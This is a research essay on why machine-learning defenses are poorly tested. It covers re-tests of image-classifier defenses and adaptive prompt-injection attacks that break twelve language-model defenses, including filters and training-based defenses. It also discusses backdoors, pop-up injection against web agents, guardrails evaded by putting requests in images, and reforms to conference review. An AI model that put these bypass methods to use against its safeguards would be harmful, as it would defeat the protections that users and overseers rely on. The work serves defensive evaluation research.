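The ramp is zero until the brightness x reaches the threshold k/10, then rises steadily. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still useful, and the errors matter less over many small steps. Against this attack, thermometer encoding alone had 0% accuracy. The version with added training fell to 30%. The same kind of training without the encoding gave 47%, so the encoding had made the classifier less robust. The designers had trained the classifier on examples from their weak attack, which did not prepare it for a stronger one.

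Cryptanalysts can test their methods on a version of a cipher with only a few rounds, which they know to be weak. Athalye and colleagues proposed similar checks for attacks on classifiers. An attack that may change the image without limit should always succeed, since it could replace a picture of a dog with one of a truck. Allowing larger changes should increase the success rate, many small steps should work better than one large one, and random guessing should not find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. If an attack does not pass these checks, its failure to break a defense is poor evidence that the defense works.

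### Thirteen defenses after testing had improved

Designers did improve their tests. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that designers tested almost no defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Designers also shared more code. Three of the ten detectors from 2017 and four of the nine defenses from 2018 had complete public code, but by 2020 outside researchers could get the code for every defense they re-tested.

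Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 recent defenses from the leading conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13, in most cases to that of an undefended model. Before publishing their results, they told the designers and offered to share their code or adversarial examples. One team did not reply, and the others all accepted that the attacks worked.

The outsiders who retested the defenses needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the designers' own. Designers often made the mistake of reusing an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without changing it to fit the new one.

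Another mistake, made in several tests, was to have the attack maximize a score that didn't measure whether an image fooled the defense. An image could get the highest possible score and still not fool it. Even a perfect search would then have failed, so more computing time could not have fixed the test.

The mistake with thermometer encoding also recurred. Many designers claimed that their defense worked better when combined with adversarial training, but many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone because the designers had trained the model with a weak attack. The k-Winners Take All defense deliberately disrupted the gradient, two years after Athalye and colleagues had shown why this gives false confidence.

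Tramèr and colleagues left open the possibility that some versions of the ideas behind these defenses could improve robustness, but only a strong adaptive test could show it.

### Why adversarial training survived

The two defenses that held in 2018 were both forms of adversarial training, in which designers train a model on adversarial examples with the correct labels. The stronger version came from Aleksander Mądry and his colleagues. It chooses the model's internal settings θ to solve

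min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where δ changes no pixel by more than ε

Adversarial training minimizes the expected worst-case loss that testers use to measure robustness. The training program approximates the worst case by running a strong attack on the current model, adjusts the model to label the resulting inputs correctly, and repeats, so the attack adapts each time the model changes. Most of the failed combinations did not train against a strong enough attack.

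Athalye and colleagues said in their talk that they could not break this defense at all, and they challenged their audience to break it. But at the limit of 0.031, its accuracy under attack was only 47%, whereas an ordinary classifier labels about 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. They also noted that the method was difficult to use on large images and gave limited protection against kinds of change not used in training.

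The other survivor, cascade adversarial training, was much less robust. It scored about 15% when the attacker could change each pixel by only half as much, while Mądry's method scored over 70% under the same limit. Cascade adversarial training survived the re-test because its designers had used a strong attack themselves and claimed only 16%.

Later assessments are similar. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) lists adversarial training among the few defenses that keep any advantage under adaptive attack, but calls its performance poor. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that only training with an attack inside the loop had been shown to give meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in the training. That limitation was still unsolved at the start of 2026. The 47% figure is for one model from 2018 and does not estimate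 the best that adversarial training can now achieve.

### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues consider the testing of language model defenses worse than the testing of image defenses a decade earlier. Even designers who went beyond reusing old prompts typically ran a general attack program without adapting it to the defense. The 12 defenses in the re-test were well known, and the authors chose them to cover four families:

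- Prompting defenses add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimized to prevent harmful answers.
- Training defenses (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks.
- Filtering defenses (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) use a separate detector to block suspicious text.
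- Secret-knowledge defenses depend on something the attacker supposedly does not know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the input. MELON runs an agent a second time on a different, harmless task, and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions.

The team attacked each defense with whichever of its methods seemed most likely to work, including programs that repeatedly revise an attack text according to how the defended system responds. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had allowed as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks to succeed, but more than 95% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against them. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. They succeeded about 90% of the time or more against three of the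 four filters, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. MELON stopped about a quarter of the attacks when the attacker did not know its design, but only 5% when the attacker did.

These designers had experience breaking other people's defenses, but their own were still broken. David Wagner, who co-wrote the 2017 and 2018 re-tests, helped design both StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Chawin Sitawarin, who also helped design StruQ, co-led the paper that broke it.

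The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the search program both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the program succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors the people, because many of them tried each combination and the program had only one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%. The contest's detailed results list a few success rates of 0.0%, which seems inconsistent with the claim that people beat every challenge. The difference may arise because those rates count an attack only if the agent also completed the user's own task, a stricter rule than the main results use.

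### How much did the defenses help?

A defense may still help even if attacks on the defended model often succeed, because they might succeed even more often without it. Nasr and colleagues ran the same search attack on undefended models. The table shows the results for two of them and the share of ordinary tasks that each system completed.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attack success | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: attack success | GPT-5 Mini: tasks completed |
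|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 75% | 47% | 76% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 73% | 69% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 39% | 81% | 42% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 59% | 56% | 61% |
| MELON | 89% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 39% | 49% | 54% |

Most of these defenses did little to protect Gemini. PIGuard helped most, but it nearly halved the number of tasks completed. For GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from 75% to 47% without any loss of useful work, although the paper concludes that prompting defenses offer no improvement over an undefended model. The reduction may be partly due to chance, because the search results vary a lot between runs. According to the paper, a larger attack budget would probably also raise the rates for GPT-5 Mini.

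Results on the undefended models also show why fixed attacks are a poor test. The benchmark's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense. A designer who added any defense to that model and ran only the standard attack would have measured a perfect score.

The study has other limits. The agent tests used 80 scenarios from a larger benchmark, and the defenses faced different tests, so their scores cannot be used to rank them. The authors also left out "plan-then-execute" defenses, such as CaMeL, in which an agent decides what to do before it reads any untrusted material. They explained that their attacks were guaranteed to fail against such defenses in most of the chosen scenarios, and that these defenses suit only some tasks. That explanation is reasonable, but the result of 12 out of 12 still excludes the one approach they expected to withstand their attacks,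 and five of them had helped design CaMeL.

### Backdoors and web agents

Researchers have found similar gaps in the testing of defenses against backdoors. An attacker creates a backdoor by tampering with a model during training, often through its data, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences. Designers had almost never tested against an attacker who knew about the defense. Over 73% of the defenses had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder image collection.

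Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments on about 15 of the backdoor defenses, using five known attacks. Results varied greatly with the data and model, and some defenses did substantially worse than their designers had claimed. Most backdoor defenses have never faced a determined attacker, so the review is better evidence of poor testing than of how many would fail against one.

Adaptive testing has begun for web agents, which are language models that click and type on websites for a user. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 test pages from copies of ten real websites. Each page shows an ordinary-looking pop-up with a button that leads somewhere harmful. The attacker knows how the defense works but not its internal parameters, and may revise the pop-up for up to ten rounds. An attack succeeds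 only if the agent completes the harmful action, such as entering a password, before the defense raises an alarm.

Attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time on average across ten defense setups for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99% of the time across eleven setups for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. These averages do not show that every defense failed, since the first would be the same if nine setups had failed completely and the tenth had stopped about 80% of attacks. Part of the problem is also that a defense that inspects only a screenshot cannot tell where a button leads.

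### Refusals that the guardrail did not produce

The guardrail experiments in *0%, 45%, or 99%* show another way to overestimate a defense. A harmful request to a protected model can fail because the guardrail blocks it or because the model itself refuses. Published success rates usually combine the two, so they can count the model's refusals as the guardrail's successes.

The researchers separated them by counting the guardrail's fixed refusal message. They sent 100 harmful requests to each system and varied only what the guardrail received:

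| What the guardrail received | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request inside an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the attacker disguised it | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

An attacker can cause the first result by putting the words in a picture, which a text-only guardrail does not process. The last result can happen only in a laboratory, because a real attacker would never supply the undisguised request. It occurs when testing software stores the original request and the attack in the same field, a flaw the researchers found in several published programs. For another defense, the same error made an insignificant drop of 3 percentage points in attack success look like a drop of 63.

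The guardrail's share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm it prevented, because blocking a request the model would have refused anyway adds little safety. Designers can measure the guardrail's benefit only by running the same attacks with and without it, and by giving it only the information it would receive in real use.

### Did the attackers choose easy targets?

Researchers who want a striking result could choose defenses that look weak, which would make the failure rate misleadingly high. The papers from 2017 and 2018 are the least susceptible to this bias because they covered every defense that met a simple rule. Together they attacked 19 defenses and broke 15 completely and two partly, but did not break the other two. Even if all four out-of-scope papers from 2018 described sound defenses, seven of that conference's 13 defenses would still have failed at least partly.

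Tramèr and colleagues had more freedom to choose. They say they reported on every defense they selected, whatever the result. But they looked for defenses that clearly illustrated an idea, and when they expected two to fail in the same way, they kept only one. All 13 had been accepted at leading conferences, though, so they were probably better than the average published defense.

Even in an unbiased sample, 13 failures out of 13 would not prove that nearly all defenses fail. If 80% of published defenses were breakable, all 13 in a random sample would fail about 5.5% of the time (0.8^13). If only half were breakable, the chance would be 1 in 8,192. If most defenses were sound, the selection would have to be very strongly biased toward breakable ones to produce this result.

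These rates are higher than the rate in the AES competition, where cryptanalysts found major weaknesses in a third of the candidates within a year. The real difference is larger, because most attacks on the AES candidates existed only as calculations, whereas the re-testers of machine learning defenses produced inputs that fooled the systems.

Carlini co-authored all four re-tests from 2017, 2018, 2020 and October 2025. A defense that none of them included may remain unbroken only because no equally skilled attacker has examined it.

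## Do review cycles and academic credit discourage breaking defenses?

Few researchers besides Carlini and his co-authors seem to find large re-tests worth their time, perhaps partly because of how machine learning researchers publish. Many well-known defenses first appeared at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three yearly conferences that accept or reject a paper within a few months. Outsiders usually start attacking a defense after its designers already have their publication. Researchers disagree about how much credit remains for whoever breaks it.

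### How long do reviewers have?

NeurIPS is the slowest of the three conferences, with 141 days between its 2026 paper deadline and its decisions. ICLR scheduled 120 days for its 2026 meeting but plans only 82 for 2027, although in its 2027 call for papers it asks experienced researchers for their "slow science". The deadline for ICML's 2026 meeting comes from ICML, and the later dates come from AIScholar's *ICML 2026*, a copy of the conference calendar. ICML has announced a slightly longer schedule for 2027.

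| Meeting | Papers due | Authors receive reviews | Decisions | Deadline to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | May 6, 2026 | July 22 | Sept. 24 | 4.6 months |
| ICML 2026 | Jan. 28, 2026 | March 24 | April 30 | 3.0 months |
| ICML 2027 | Jan. 22, 2027 | not yet listed | May 3 | 3.3 months |
| ICLR 2026 | Sept. 24, 2025 | Nov. 11 | Jan. 22, 2026 | 3.9 months |
| ICLR 2027 | Sept. 25, 2026 | Nov. 5 | Dec. 16 | 2.7 months |

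Each phase of public attack in the AES competition lasted a year or more. Conference reviewers have six to eleven weeks at most, because they have to finish before the authors see their reviews. In *Position*, a paper that proposes a conference track for refutations, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) write that finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters takes much longer.

Carlini (2020) wrote in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that he and three co-authors had spent two months breaking the 13 defenses in their 2020 re-test. If all four had done nothing else, that would be eight months of work, or nearly three weeks to test each defense properly. They probably had other work, so the true figure may be lower, but they were also unusually practiced attackers. Carlini estimated that the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS meetings had each received between 50 and 100 defenses.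 At that rate, testing one conference's defenses would take one expert between two and a half and five years.

Few reviewers have the experience needed to test a defense. If nine in ten defenses got at least one reviewer who did (an invented figure), five to ten defenses out of 50 to 100 would still get none. Carlini thought that a few broken defenses got into every conference by luck, because no such reviewer was there to object.

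The shortage has probably become worse since 2020. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, up about tenfold in less than a decade. ICML's organizers say the number of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than the number of papers. Conferences now require many authors to review other papers if they submit their own. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, because reviewers connected with them had broken the rules on using language models.

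Reviewers can still catch some errors by reading closely, such as the contradictory results in the thermometer encoding paper. But designers can also give reviewers false assurances. Carlini complained that designers whose defenses were re-tested in 2020 had argued at length that their results did not come from disrupting the attacker's gradients, when they did.

With language models, reviewers can rely less on checking that an attack with no limits always succeeds. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that automatic attacks on language models often fail even when the attacker's text is unrestricted and the model has no added defense. Attacks have improved since then, but even Nasr and colleagues' search program sometimes failed against an undefended GPT-5 Mini.

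### What happens to a paper when its defense breaks?

Usually nothing happens to an accepted paper that is later found to be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the largest machine learning conferences, unlike journals, have no editors who can retract a paper and no way to attach a correction. Only the authors can withdraw it, and they rarely do, even when they admit a mistake. ICLR lets other researchers post comments during review, but these are hard to find later and no independent expert checks them.

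Retraction would be the wrong remedy for most broken defenses. The thermometer encoding paper, for example, reported its results correctly. It needed a prominent note saying that a better attack had since broken the defense.

Without such notes, researchers may not learn that a defense failed and may keep citing it and building on it. Nobody knows how common this is. Schaeffer and colleagues say that peer-reviewed evidence on criticism after publication is scarce, and they offer two anecdotes about citations, neither of which concerns a defense. Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. A critique of a well-known paper on why adversarial examples exist has only 2% as many citations as the paper.

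These figures don't prove that readers missed the criticism, because someone who uses a paper doesn't have to cite every reply to it. A paper may also cite a defense because it failed. Checking how later papers describe the re-tested defenses would give better evidence.

A peer-reviewed refutation also arrives late. Suppose an outsider started attacking a defense on September 24, 2026, the day NeurIPS accepted it. ICLR's deadline was the next day, so the outsider would probably submit to ICML in January and get a decision on May 3, 2027, about a year after the designers submitted their paper. The outsider could post the result online sooner, but without the peer review that the defense had already passed.

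### Do re-tests get too little credit?

Attack papers come in two kinds, which may earn different amounts of credit. Some introduce a new attack method, which other researchers can use on many systems and will cite when they do. Others show, often with existing methods, that a particular published defense does not work. These results are mainly useful to people who were considering that defense.

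In their 2018 conference talk, Athalye and colleagues asked for more papers of this second kind. They argued that a designer can do only a limited amount of testing in a single paper, so others have to continue the work.

Schaeffer and colleagues give examples of what discourages people from writing refutations. One researcher found that a new training method had beaten a standard one only because the new method's inventors had not tuned the standard one properly. The researcher announced this on Twitter but never wrote a paper, believing the field would not value it. Another critic submitted to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which invites reproducibility studies, but still had to argue hard with indifferent reviewers. Occasionally a reviewer opposes a critique because of ties to the criticized work. Schaeffer and several of his co-authors have written refutations themselves,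 so they know these problems firsthand but would also benefit from a change.

Carlini's essay describes a related problem with designers' incentives. Someone who has spent six months building a defense has little reason to try hard to break it, because success would leave them with nothing to publish. He doesn't think anyone tests badly on purpose. Good attacks take time, and people with little time tend to skip work that nobody requires and that can only hurt them. This makes outside tests more necessary, but it doesn't show that outsiders get too little credit for them.

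Re-testing a defense may take too much money and effort, even when the work is well rewarded. Schwinn and colleagues counted more than 50 defenses from leading conferences that outsiders broke when most research concerned images. They predicted that this would not happen again with language models. Even the smallest models in common tests have more than 7 billion parameters, which makes them expensive to run, and adapting an attack to a defense still takes a lot of human effort. They concluded that many researchers would lack "the resources or incentive" to test other people's defenses.

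The prediction was too pessimistic about whether anyone would do this work. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 language model defenses. But their study included a large contest with cash prizes, which few university groups would pay for just to check someone else's work, so the prediction could still be right about ordinary researchers.

Tests of commercial models can also go out of date quickly. In 2023 researchers developed attacks on public models that also worked on the largest commercial ones. Some companies soon changed their models to resist the attacks. According to Schwinn and colleagues, outsiders could not tell whether the models had become more robust or had merely gained a filter against those attacks. An academic may spend months testing a model that is no longer available when the paper comes out.

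### Or do attackers get too much?

The opposing view is that defense research, rather than attack research, needs encouragement. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* supports this view by counting the attack and defense papers cited in 16 articles that organize research on AI security topics. Those articles cite 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper. In 15 other surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15.

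These ratios depend heavily on which articles the author included. Before duplicates are removed, the 16 articles list 787 attacks and 563 defenses. Leaving out a single article, about how researchers test one class of attack, makes the totals nearly equal, at 615 and 558. Leaving out the article on provable defenses instead gives 768 and 401. The average of 2.15 also gives short and long surveys equal weight, whereas adding up the entries in the same 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defenses, a ratio of 1.68. Attacks outnumber defenses in all of these counts, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

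The differences between conferences are more informative.

| Conference | Field | Attack papers per defense paper |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | Security | 1.95 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |

In this sample, security conferences published far more attacks than defenses, while the three machine learning conferences published slightly more defenses. The imbalance is therefore weakest at the conferences that published most of the defenses in the re-tests. Computer vision conferences, where much of the work on adversarial examples appears, have an even higher ratio of attacks to defenses than the security conferences, at 4.64 for CVPR and 17 for ECCV.

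The author also explains why defenses might be harder to publish. Readers expect more proof from a defense than from an attack, and a later attack can still overturn the result. Attackers get something new to break with every new model. Some defenses weaken protection against a different threat. A university group can demonstrate an attack with ordinary laboratory equipment, but the defense may require a redesigned chip.

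One objection is that a young field should study attacks first, because it has to understand threats before it can defend against them. The author replies that the gap widened between 2017 and 2022, when the field was maturing. Another objection is that useful defenses already exist but are hard to put into products. Companies may also use defenses they never publish, which a count of papers would miss. The author accepts that both could be true in some areas, but argues that private defenses do not help the field learn what works.

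Carlini agrees with part of this case, although he is best known for attacks. He wrote in 2020 that reviewers seemed to reject any defense that did not claim to work against every kind of attacker, so good papers with narrower claims were rejected while papers with sweeping, incorrect claims were accepted.

The two complaints are compatible, because the count does not separate new attacks from re-tests. A field that rewards new attacks but gives little credit for re-testing a named defense might have too many attack papers and too few re-tests. The count's author also notes that many papers on one popular attack, which tries to detect whether a model was trained on a particular record, rely on weak or flawed experiments. Outsiders could usefully re-test those attacks too.

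The strongest evidence against the idea that re-tests go unrewarded is that the 2018 re-test by Athalye and colleagues, who called for more such work, won one of the field's highest honors. It was one of two Best Paper Award winners at that year's ICML conference (ICML, 2018). But besides breaking named defenses, the paper identified a fault that seven of them shared and introduced new techniques for getting around it. Schaeffer and colleagues mention another critique that won an award, a 2021 re-examination of more than a dozen prominent papers on reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error.

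A critique of a single paper gives a prize committee less to reward. In 2022 ICML gave an Outstanding Paper award to a method for training models on condensed data. Its designers said the method would protect privacy. Carlini and two colleagues replied in a preprint that it gave no more privacy than a naive alternative, and that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the conclusion.

A few cases can't establish how the field assigns credit, but they suggest that re-tests do best when they cover many papers and teach a general lesson. That could leave many defenses untested. When Tramèr and colleagues expected two defenses to fail in the same way, they attacked only one. This was sensible for a paper about common mistakes, but it didn't show people considering the other defense whether it worked.

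### How cryptographers reward a break

Cryptographers give prizes for attacks on a single scheme. Castryck and Decru (2022) posted *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, their attack on SIKE's underlying design, on July 30, 2022, 25 days after NIST kept SIKE in its competition. They presented it the following April at Eurocrypt, a leading cryptography conference (Castryck and Decru, 2023). NCC Group's *Eurocrypt 2023 Death of a KEM* (2023) reports that it won the best paper award and that two related attacks received honorable mentions. One was by Damien Robert, and the other was *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* by Maino, Martindale and colleagues (2023).

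The SIKE attack is limited evidence for this comparison, because it was also a surprising new method that defeated a prominent candidate, and a machine learning paper with those qualities might win a prize too. More ordinary attacks are better evidence of how cryptographers assign credit. Leading conferences accept even small improvements to attacks on weakened ciphers, such as AES reduced to seven rounds, and cryptanalysts can build a career on such results without finding a flaw common to many ciphers.

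Cryptographers do not publish faster, however. Nearly nine months passed between the first version of the SIKE attack and its presentation at Eurocrypt, longer than any of the machine learning review periods in the table. The delay did little harm, because other cryptographers could read the attack online and check it by running a program. They also knew the attack affected NIST's decision on SIKE, which was still under consideration. When outsiders break a machine learning defense, there is usually no list of candidates to remove it from.

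Competition rules also require designers to state their claims, so everyone can tell whether an attack counts as a break. Some machine learning designers leave their claims unclear. InstaHide, a method for hiding private training data, won second place in a Bell Labs competition, but its designers called it private without defining privacy. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Carlini's objection that nobody could write a paper breaking such a claim.

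### Would publishing reforms help?

Schaeffer and colleagues want the big conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Its reviewers would judge whether a critique was correct and important, without expecting a new method. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticized, and the original authors could respond. NeurIPS created a separate track for datasets for similar reasons, after too few people had submitted such work to its main track. NeurIPS published *Position* in 2025, but that does not commit the conference to creating the track.

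Critics of the idea fear petty or hostile submissions, and refutations can also be wrong. One team announced that a defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere was not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. Inviting the designers to respond would help catch such mistakes. Reviewers could also test the attackers' altered inputs themselves.

NeurIPS is trying something more limited in 2026. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* makes the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an existing program for checking published results, an official track of the conference. The track is open to failures to reproduce a result as well as confirmations. However, TMLR must first accept the paper, which will not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings and so may carry less prestige. The track covers reproductions of papers published since 2025, which include many language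 model defenses but none of the older image defenses.

Reproducing a defense's results is also a weaker test than attacking it. A team that faithfully repeated the thermometer encoding experiments would have confirmed the designers' result. The track does accept studies of whether a claim holds more generally, which could cover a new attack, and the main NeurIPS call encourages work on the limits of existing methods. The stated policies therefore allow re-tests, but reviewers may not value them as highly as new defenses.

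A public record of broken defenses would be easier to set up than a new track. In their 2018 talk, Athalye and colleagues directed their audience to robust-ml.org to follow progress. A reader could look up a defense on such a site before using it, instead of searching for criticism in papers and comments. But a list of breaks alone would make an untested defense look as good as one that had survived many attacks. The record would also have to list who had tried and failed, and researchers have even less reason to write up a failed attack than a successful one.

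Schwinn and colleagues favor public rankings in which everyone uses the same models and attacks. Earlier rankings of image defenses worked this way and excluded designs that were hard to test, such as those that relied on randomness. For commercial systems, they suggest that companies give researchers access to fixed versions of their models for a guaranteed period, so that others can repeat the tests. Shared attacks would make careless evaluations easy to expose, but Schwinn and colleagues still consider attacks adapted to each defense crucial.

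Reviewers could also start accepting defenses with modest claims, as Carlini suggests. This would require almost no extra effort and would give designers less reason to avoid testing against strong attacks, since honestly reporting a low score would no longer get a paper rejected.

The most demanding reform would require outsiders to attack a defense before a conference accepts it. At Carlini's 2020 numbers, this would take years of expert work for each meeting. Organizers could reduce the work by testing only the papers they were about to accept, or they could accept a defense provisionally and confirm it if nobody had broken it after a year. The AES competition also rewarded its winner only after rivals had had time to attack it. But a year without a break is weak evidence of security if nobody tried to attack the defense, so the conference would still have to give attackers a reason to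 spend weeks on someone else's work.

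## What have public contests for machine learning defenses shown?

A prize or a place in a public ranking can persuade attackers to spend weeks on someone else's defense. Organizers have offered these incentives since 2017, first for attacks on image classifiers and later for attacks on language models. Some organizers had cryptography in mind, but none copied the AES competition closely.

### The best average wins

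Google Brain ran a large contest at the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) argued that a contest is less conclusive than a proof but much closer to a real attack than a designer's own test, because both sides want to win.

The contest opened in July 2017 and closed on October 1, with three optional trial runs. Teams submitted 107 defenses and 156 attack programs. The organizers ran every attack on 5,000 secret pictures and then gave the altered pictures to every defense. The maximum change an attack could make to each pixel ranged from 4 to 16 brightness levels out of 255. A defense's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks.

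| Defense | Final rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organizers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The last column matters more than the one that decided the ranking, because a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. Cryptographers likewise judge a cipher by the best known attack, regardless of how many others failed. Judging from the published scores, 145 attacks counted toward the average. One of them caused about an eighth of the winner's errors, but dozens of weak attacks diluted its effect. If the ranking had used the worst case, the defense in 24th place would have won, even though it mislabeled nearly half the pictures in that case.

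The attackers also could not read the defenses or test images on them, so they wrote general attacks and hoped these would work on unknown classifiers. Even with access, they would have had little reason to study a particular rival, because 105 defenses counted toward an attack's score and defeating one completely added less than one percentage point. In the AES competition, by contrast, a team could read a rival's design and eliminate it with one good attack.

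The winning team, from Tsinghua University, had trained a program to remove adversarial changes from a picture before classifying it. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the entry combined four classifiers, each with its own denoiser. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked the published method with full access to the model and used existing techniques to reduce its accuracy to 0%, with changes of at most 4 levels per pixel, the smallest limit in the contest. They did not attack the four-part contest entry, but there is no apparent reason to think that averaging four such models would have protected it. Kurakin and colleagues had warned that denoising fails against an attacker who knows about it.

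The baseline in the table suggests how much secrecy helped the other entries. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that the baseline's designers published the model after the first trial run, so entrants could attack it directly. That probably helps explain why its worst result was so low.

### One target, four years

Mądry's group, whose adversarial training survived the 2018 re-test, set up a different kind of contest in June 2017. It trained a network to recognize MNIST digits and invited anyone to fool it under the rules in *mnist challenge*, which allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The group published the network's design and training program but at first kept its weights (the numbers it had learned) secret. It also published a SHA-256 fingerprint of the weights file so that anyone could later check that the group had not swapped in another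 network.

While the weights were secret, the most successful attack reduced accuracy to 92.76%. The group released the weights in October 2017 and opened a second ranking in November with its own attacks as the first entries. The best of these reduced accuracy to 89.62%. Over the next four years, nine people contributed the twelve outside attacks on the list. The best one, from August 2021, reduced accuracy to 88.00%, which is 162 more errors per 10,000 images than the group's best attack caused. The group stopped taking submissions in May 2022.

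This record resembles the one for seven-round AES. Everyone attacked the same published target, each improvement was small, and a reader can see who tried and how far they got. The record is good evidence that the designers had tested their network properly and that its true accuracy under this kind of attack is not far below 88%. A new method could still lower the figure, as the 2026 attack on AES lowered a record that had stood for 13 years.

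However, 88% accuracy means that attackers succeeded on 12% of the pictures, on one of the easiest tasks in the field. Nobody would keep a cipher that revealed one message in eight. The challenge also tested only one network, so it gave no one a reason to submit a better one. The group ran a harder version with small color pictures and released that network's weights in December 2017, according to *cifar10 challenge*.

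### Letting the attackers come back

In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest for 2018 in which attackers could try out the actual entries. They objected that the 2017 defenses had faced only generic attacks, which are much easier to resist. They wrote that the real test of a model, as in cryptography, is how well it withstands attacks designed against it.

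An attack program could submit up to 1,000 altered versions of each picture to a model, but received only the model's label for each one. The contest was to run from July to November. Teams could submit a revised entry every day, and every two weeks the organizers would pick the five best models and the five best attacks and test all new submissions against them. This is the clearest case of a defense contest with repeated rounds, about eight in four months, in which defenders revised their models and attackers tried again.

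The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge scored each model by the typical size of the smallest change that fooled it. *Guessing Smart* (2018), by an entrant who came second in one of the attack tracks, reports that more than 60 teams took part. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports about 2,000 submissions and says that attackers had to make changes 11% larger to fool the winning defense, TRADES, than to fool the runner-up. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* lists prizes of $15,000 in computing credits, or $250 for each of the top 20 teams in each of the three tracks.

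*Guessing Smart* reports, based on what other entrants said, that most winning models used adversarial training against several models at once and that denoisers were "notably absent". A denoiser had won the year before. Letting attackers test the entries seems to have changed which defenses did well, and it favored adversarial training, which had also survived the independent re-tests.

The format still did not subject defenses to full scrutiny. Entrants had to publish their code only to qualify for the final scoring, so for most of the contest attackers had to guess how a defense worked. Two weeks is also very little time to understand someone else's design. NIST froze the AES candidates for about a year at a time and counted security repairs against a cipher. In the 2018 contest, a team could replace a broken model overnight without penalty, which helps progress but leaves less time to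 attack any one version.

### The contest that did not start

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed the most ambitious contest. It would set a pass mark for defenses, whereas earlier contests had ranked them against each other.

The task was to tell birds from bicycles. A defense could answer "bird", answer "bicycle" or abstain, but it had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, so that nobody could win by always abstaining. Attackers would receive everything, including the trained model and the code that produced it. They could submit any picture, however different it was from the real photographs in the collection. A single picture broke the defense if at least three human judges all agreed that it plainly showed a bird and the model confidently answered "bicycle".

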